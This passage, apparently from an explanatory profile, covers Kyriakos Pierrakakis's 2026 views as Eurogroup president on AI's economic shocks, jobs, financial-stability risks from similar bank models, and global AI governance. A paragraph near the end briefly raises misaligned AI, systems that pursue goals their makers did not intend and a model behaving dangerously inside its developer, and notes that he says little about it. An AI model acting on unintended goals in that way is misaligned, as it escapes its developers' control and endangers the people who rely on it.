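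Papastergiou answered doubts about the balance between rules and growth by saying that Greece was pursuing "innovation with regulation", iefimerida reported, and he gave Daedalus as an example of progress. That does not address the committee's main worry, the loss of skilled people. The committee wanted companies such as Microsoft and Google to open research centres in Greece, and suggested that those winning large public contracts be required to spend part of the money on research there. A data centre brings computing power and construction work, but it gives Greek scientists abroad little reason to return.

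## What does he say about AI, its risks and Europe's response?

Pierrakakis now talks about AI mainly as a finance minister. His fullest statement is probably a speech at London Business School on 30 November 2026, which the Eurogroup released the next day. Its title, according to News 24/7, was "Frontier AI: Global Governance, Political Economy and Financial Stability". He argued that AI is a macroeconomic force as well as a technology, and that people understand its capabilities far better than how it will affect the economy.

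He gave the speech as Eurogroup president, a post he says limits him to the ministers' consensus. But the speech goes well beyond anything the ministers seem to have agreed, so much of the argument is probably his own.

### Three shocks at different speeds

Pierrakakis described AI as "three simultaneous economic shocks", according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns* (2026):

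- An investment shock, as technology companies pay for data centres, advanced chips and electricity networks. This has already begun.
- A productivity shock, as companies and workers produce more with AI. This may take much longer.
- A distributional shock, as AI changes who gains and who loses. Voters may feel this before the productivity gains have spread.

The timing matters because the costs come before the benefits. He said that governments and large technology companies increasingly compete for the same capital, energy and skilled staff, and that the era of cheap capital is over. In an example reported by newsit.gr, investment comes five years before the full productivity gains. During those years an economy could face more expensive borrowing, strained power grids and upheaval in the labour market, without the gains that would justify the spending. Governments therefore cannot count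 on future productivity to pay for today's obligations.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay could cost. If a government's debt equals one year's GDP and competition for capital raises its interest rate by one percentage point, it eventually pays an extra 1% of GDP in interest every year. AI could offset this by raising growth. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) gives half a percentage point a year as a possible gain for the world over the next decade. If the government gets that gain and collects 40% of GDP in tax, each year of extra growth raises its annual tax revenue by about 0.2% of GDP. It then needs five years to cover the extra interest, or ten if the growth starts five years late.

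Interest costs rise only as old debt falls due. Greece is better protected than most countries because much of its debt consists of long-term loans from other euro countries and their rescue funds. But EU governments plan their budgets four or five years ahead, and voters may judge them sooner.

There is good evidence for the first shock. Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), writes that the companies running the largest data centres increased their share of investment-grade bond issuance from less than 1% to 10% in two years. These companies clearly compete with other borrowers for savings, though the figure does not show how much this has added to any government's borrowing costs. Georgieva also expects AI to raise demand before it raises productive capacity, so Pierrakakis's first two shocks are close to the IMF's view. He puts more weight on the politics of the gap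 between them.

According to Georgieva, the short-run boost to growth goes especially to the United States and to the Asian countries that supply the hardware. European governments could then pay higher interest rates during a boom that mostly raises growth elsewhere. European energy is also already expensive, and Pierrakakis expects electricity prices and grid capacity to influence where companies invest.

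He also compared the present with the dot-com boom, to distinguish a technology's long-term potential from the price of assets linked to it. The internet did change the economy, but many people who bought internet shares in 1999 lost most of their money. According to a paper that the ECB (2026) published from its annual forum, there is less reason to worry about a bubble because investors still distinguish between companies, with some chipmakers valued very highly while parts of the software industry have sold off sharply. That is a fair objection, but prices can fall hard without a classic bubble. Georgieva points out that the big data-centre companies invest in AI developers, which then buy computing power from them, so one disappointment could hurt many firms.

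His most practical proposal was for finance ministries to include "alternative AI scenarios" in their medium-term budget plans. He wants central banks to do something similar when they assess financial stability, bankingnews.gr reported. A ministry could project its debt if the gains from AI come quickly, if they come five years late, and if AI shares crash, then check whether its budget would hold up in all three cases. This takes few resources and does not require anyone to predict correctly how AI will develop. Pierrakakis could do it himself as Greek finance minister, but it is unclear whether his ministry has.

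### Jobs and the productivity gap

Pierrakakis said the challenge for jobs may be "mass transition" rather than mass unemployment. He expects AI to affect highly skilled work as well as routine tasks, and wants education systems to prepare people to retrain repeatedly over a longer working life.

Early evidence from 2026 fits this. Georgieva found "no apparent impact on the job market", even though most jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI. A job is exposed if AI could affect its tasks, whether or not that threatens the job itself. IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that demand for workers had fallen by about 10% in highly exposed occupations but had grown for workers who can use AI. That looks more like a shift between jobs than a collapse in employment.

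The distinction between transition and unemployment is less comforting for the people who lose their jobs. A translator who loses her job at 55 and takes three years to find another kind of work has made a transition, but she was also unemployed for three years. If jobs disappear faster than people can retrain, mass transition becomes mass unemployment for a while. Governments would also need most of the money for retraining in the years when, by his argument, they have the least to spare.

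Others share his concern. In July 2026, more than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called for urgent policies on AI's economic impact, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026).

Pierrakakis also said that AI could either narrow or widen Europe's productivity gap with the United States. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put EU labour productivity at less than 80% of the American level. Draghi found that, outside the technology sector, productivity had grown at about the same rate in the EU and the United States for two decades. Europe therefore has reason to fear falling behind again with AI, although its effects may differ from those of earlier technologies.

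Pierrakakis says the gap will either narrow or widen, depending on whether organisations redesign themselves around AI tools or just give the tools to staff. The forecast alone is hard to get wrong, so his explanation is more useful. If an insurance clerk drafts letters in half the time but each letter still waits a week for two signatures, the customer barely notices. Pierrakakis has long made the same argument about gov.gr.

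In June 2026 he told the Eurogroup, according to his page at the Council of the EU, "Europe does not have a talent deficit. It has a scale deficit." He meant that Europe produces innovations but too rarely builds global companies from them. The committee behind the 2024 Blueprint worried more about Greece losing its scientists. The two concerns are compatible, since scientists often leave for the places where the big companies are.

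Pierrakakis proposes mobilising European savings, integrating capital markets and adopting an explicit strategy for spreading AI through the economy. The EU has been trying to integrate its capital markets since 2015 but has not finished. He has said that countries often support such reforms in principle and then let national concerns slow them down, To Vima reported.

### Similar models in finance

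Banks and other financial firms use AI to assess credit, manage risk and detect fraud. Pierrakakis warned that if they rely on similar models and data, their decisions could become faster and more uniform, making the system "collectively more fragile".

Suppose ten banks hold commercial property loans and each judges the risk in its own way. When property prices dip, some banks sell and others buy. If all ten use models from one supplier, trained on the same data, they may all decide to sell on the same morning. Prices then fall further, the models' risk estimates rise, and the banks sell again. The banks are worse off as a group, even though each may have bought a better model than its old one.

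Something like this happened in August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar quantitative strategies lost heavily within days, as forced sales by some drove down the value of what the others held. The episode is evidence that the mechanism is real, but the funds' models were far simpler than today's AI, so it is weak evidence of how likely the mechanism is now. Banks can also adapt a shared model with their own data, and supervisors can require people to check large decisions.

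Central bankers have similar concerns. Weistroffer (2026) addressed the subject for the ECB in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, twelve days before the London speech. Cornelia Holthausen, an ECB official, warned the same week of multiple risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026). But much of what they share is uncertainty. At the ECB's conference in July, the consensus was that AI could cause problems that central bankers "can't even imagine right now", according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). For now, the case against shared models is based more on reasoning and older market episodes than on a crisis that AI has caused.

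### Arms races and global rules

The Brussels Times reported that in London, Pierrakakis compared AI partly to the moon race and partly to a "democratised nuclear arms race". He used the arms race comparison to mean that abilities that once required a state's resources may reach companies, small organisations and "potentially malicious individuals".

Cyberattacks are the most immediate example. In June 2026, Georgieva warned that AI in the same class as Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, "can be used to destroy the financial system", according to The Next Web (2026). The ECB had already told euro area banks to tighten their defences.

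The nuclear comparison is limited because AI is harder to contain. Inspectors can look for and measure the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, but anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them. However, training the most powerful models still takes enormous numbers of chips, which governments can inspect.

Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, has used the comparison to call for AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Lykavitos.gr reported from the Athens Democracy Forum that Pierrakakis had called for a framework of global governance. He does not seem to have proposed a treaty, an inspectorate or limits on what companies may build.

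At that forum, on 1 October 2026, he told Thomas Friedman that no country can regulate AI alone. According to Μπαζαίος, he said that states and institutions need redesigning, and that the task is to limit AI's risks while releasing its potential. He reportedly called institutions the software of democracy, and said that technology changes exponentially while people perceive change as linear. Something that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, but someone who assumes the first year's increase will simply repeat would expect only sixfold growth. A parliament that makes this mistake writes rules for AI systems that are out of date by the time the rules apply.

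Pierrakakis says governments must adapt much faster. He also wants people who understand technology to help make policy alongside economists and lawyers, skai.gr reported. That is sensible, but it does not settle what the rules should be.

Greece can regulate how its own ministries use AI, even though it has no control over how an American company trains a model used worldwide, so the claim that no country can regulate AI alone is only partly right. Pierrakakis's 2022 law regulated ministries' use of AI by requiring a legal basis and a study of possible harm. Parliament had repealed those rules a few months before he spoke in Athens.

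The fear of an "AI September 11" raised in the conversation was Friedman's. He reportedly said he thought the minister shared it, but this is weak evidence of what Pierrakakis himself expects.

Pierrakakis seems to say little about misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) or loss of control, though he may have raised the subject somewhere, since newspapers print only parts of his speeches. In the dangers he describes, people misuse AI, markets fail or workers lose out. A global framework would need different measures for misalignment than for misuse. Restricting access to powerful models could keep them away from criminals, but it would do little about a model that behaves dangerously inside the company that built it. That risk calls for testing and perhaps limits on development.

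### What the Eurogroup has done

As president of the Eurogroup, Pierrakakis sets its agenda, and he has put AI on it. At the start of July 2026 he told Politico that he wanted the ministers to deal with AI and cybersecurity, according to iefimerida.gr's *Πιερρακάκης στο POLITICO* (2026). On 3 July, skai.gr reported that he had proposed a separate workstream on AI.

Six days later the ministers met Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral. According to The Sofia Globe, they discussed how AI could affect financial stability and what conditions Europe must create for its own technology companies. Mensch knows a good deal about building AI in Europe, but his company would benefit from European money and contracts, so the ministers would do well to hear also from independent researchers and from banks that use AI.

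In his remarks after the Eurogroup meeting of 9 July 2026, Pierrakakis said budgets, public debt and fiscal rules remain at the core of the group's mission. But he argued that technology, AI, energy security and geopolitics are no longer separate policy areas, and that finance ministers have to deal with them too.

No Eurogroup decision on AI since then is easy to find, and it is unclear how far the workstream has progressed. The group cannot pass laws, so it can at most produce shared analysis and a common position for others to act on. It could produce a common set of AI scenarios for national budgets, which would turn the main proposal of the London speech into something people could check.

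At a conference in July, Pierrakakis proposed a common European auction of the radio spectrum that 5G and 6G mobile networks use, according to Cyprus Mail's *Eurogroup chief backs digital euro rollout by 2029* (2026). Each country now sells its own licences. Under his plan, a more centralised auction would help to fund technology across the EU. The obvious obstacle is that his fellow ministers would have to agree to share income that national treasuries now keep.

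### What changed after 2025

A year earlier, Pierrakakis had talked mostly about adopting AI. In September 2025 he said European countries should work together in strategic areas and simplify public procurement for AI and cybersecurity, according to Proto Thema (2025). In October he reportedly called for AI in every part of the economy and the state.

In November 2026, Pierrakakis said Greece could play a leading role in AI if it fully digitised the state first, iefimerida.gr reported. Two weeks later, in London, he said that failing to adopt AI also carries risks, and that Europe should be ambitious about the opportunities and serious about the risks, "not the reverse", according to emakedonia.gr's *Κ. Πιερρακάκης από London Business School* (2026).

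He has added a much longer account of what could go wrong, from higher borrowing costs to malicious users. His new job probably explains part of the change, since a Eurogroup president has to think about financial stability. In 2026, AI also became much more capable and central bankers grew more worried.

Some of his aims now conflict. According to Euro2day's *Pierrakakis*, he wants Europe to avoid one-sided dependencies on other powers, though not to become fully self-sufficient. Yet the quickest way for a Greek ministry or bank to adopt AI is often to buy it from one of a few American companies. That would deepen the dependence, and if enough banks did it, they would end up with the similar models he warned about in London. Adopting AI more slowly, with more European suppliers, would reduce both risks but delay the productivity gains he says governments are already waiting for.
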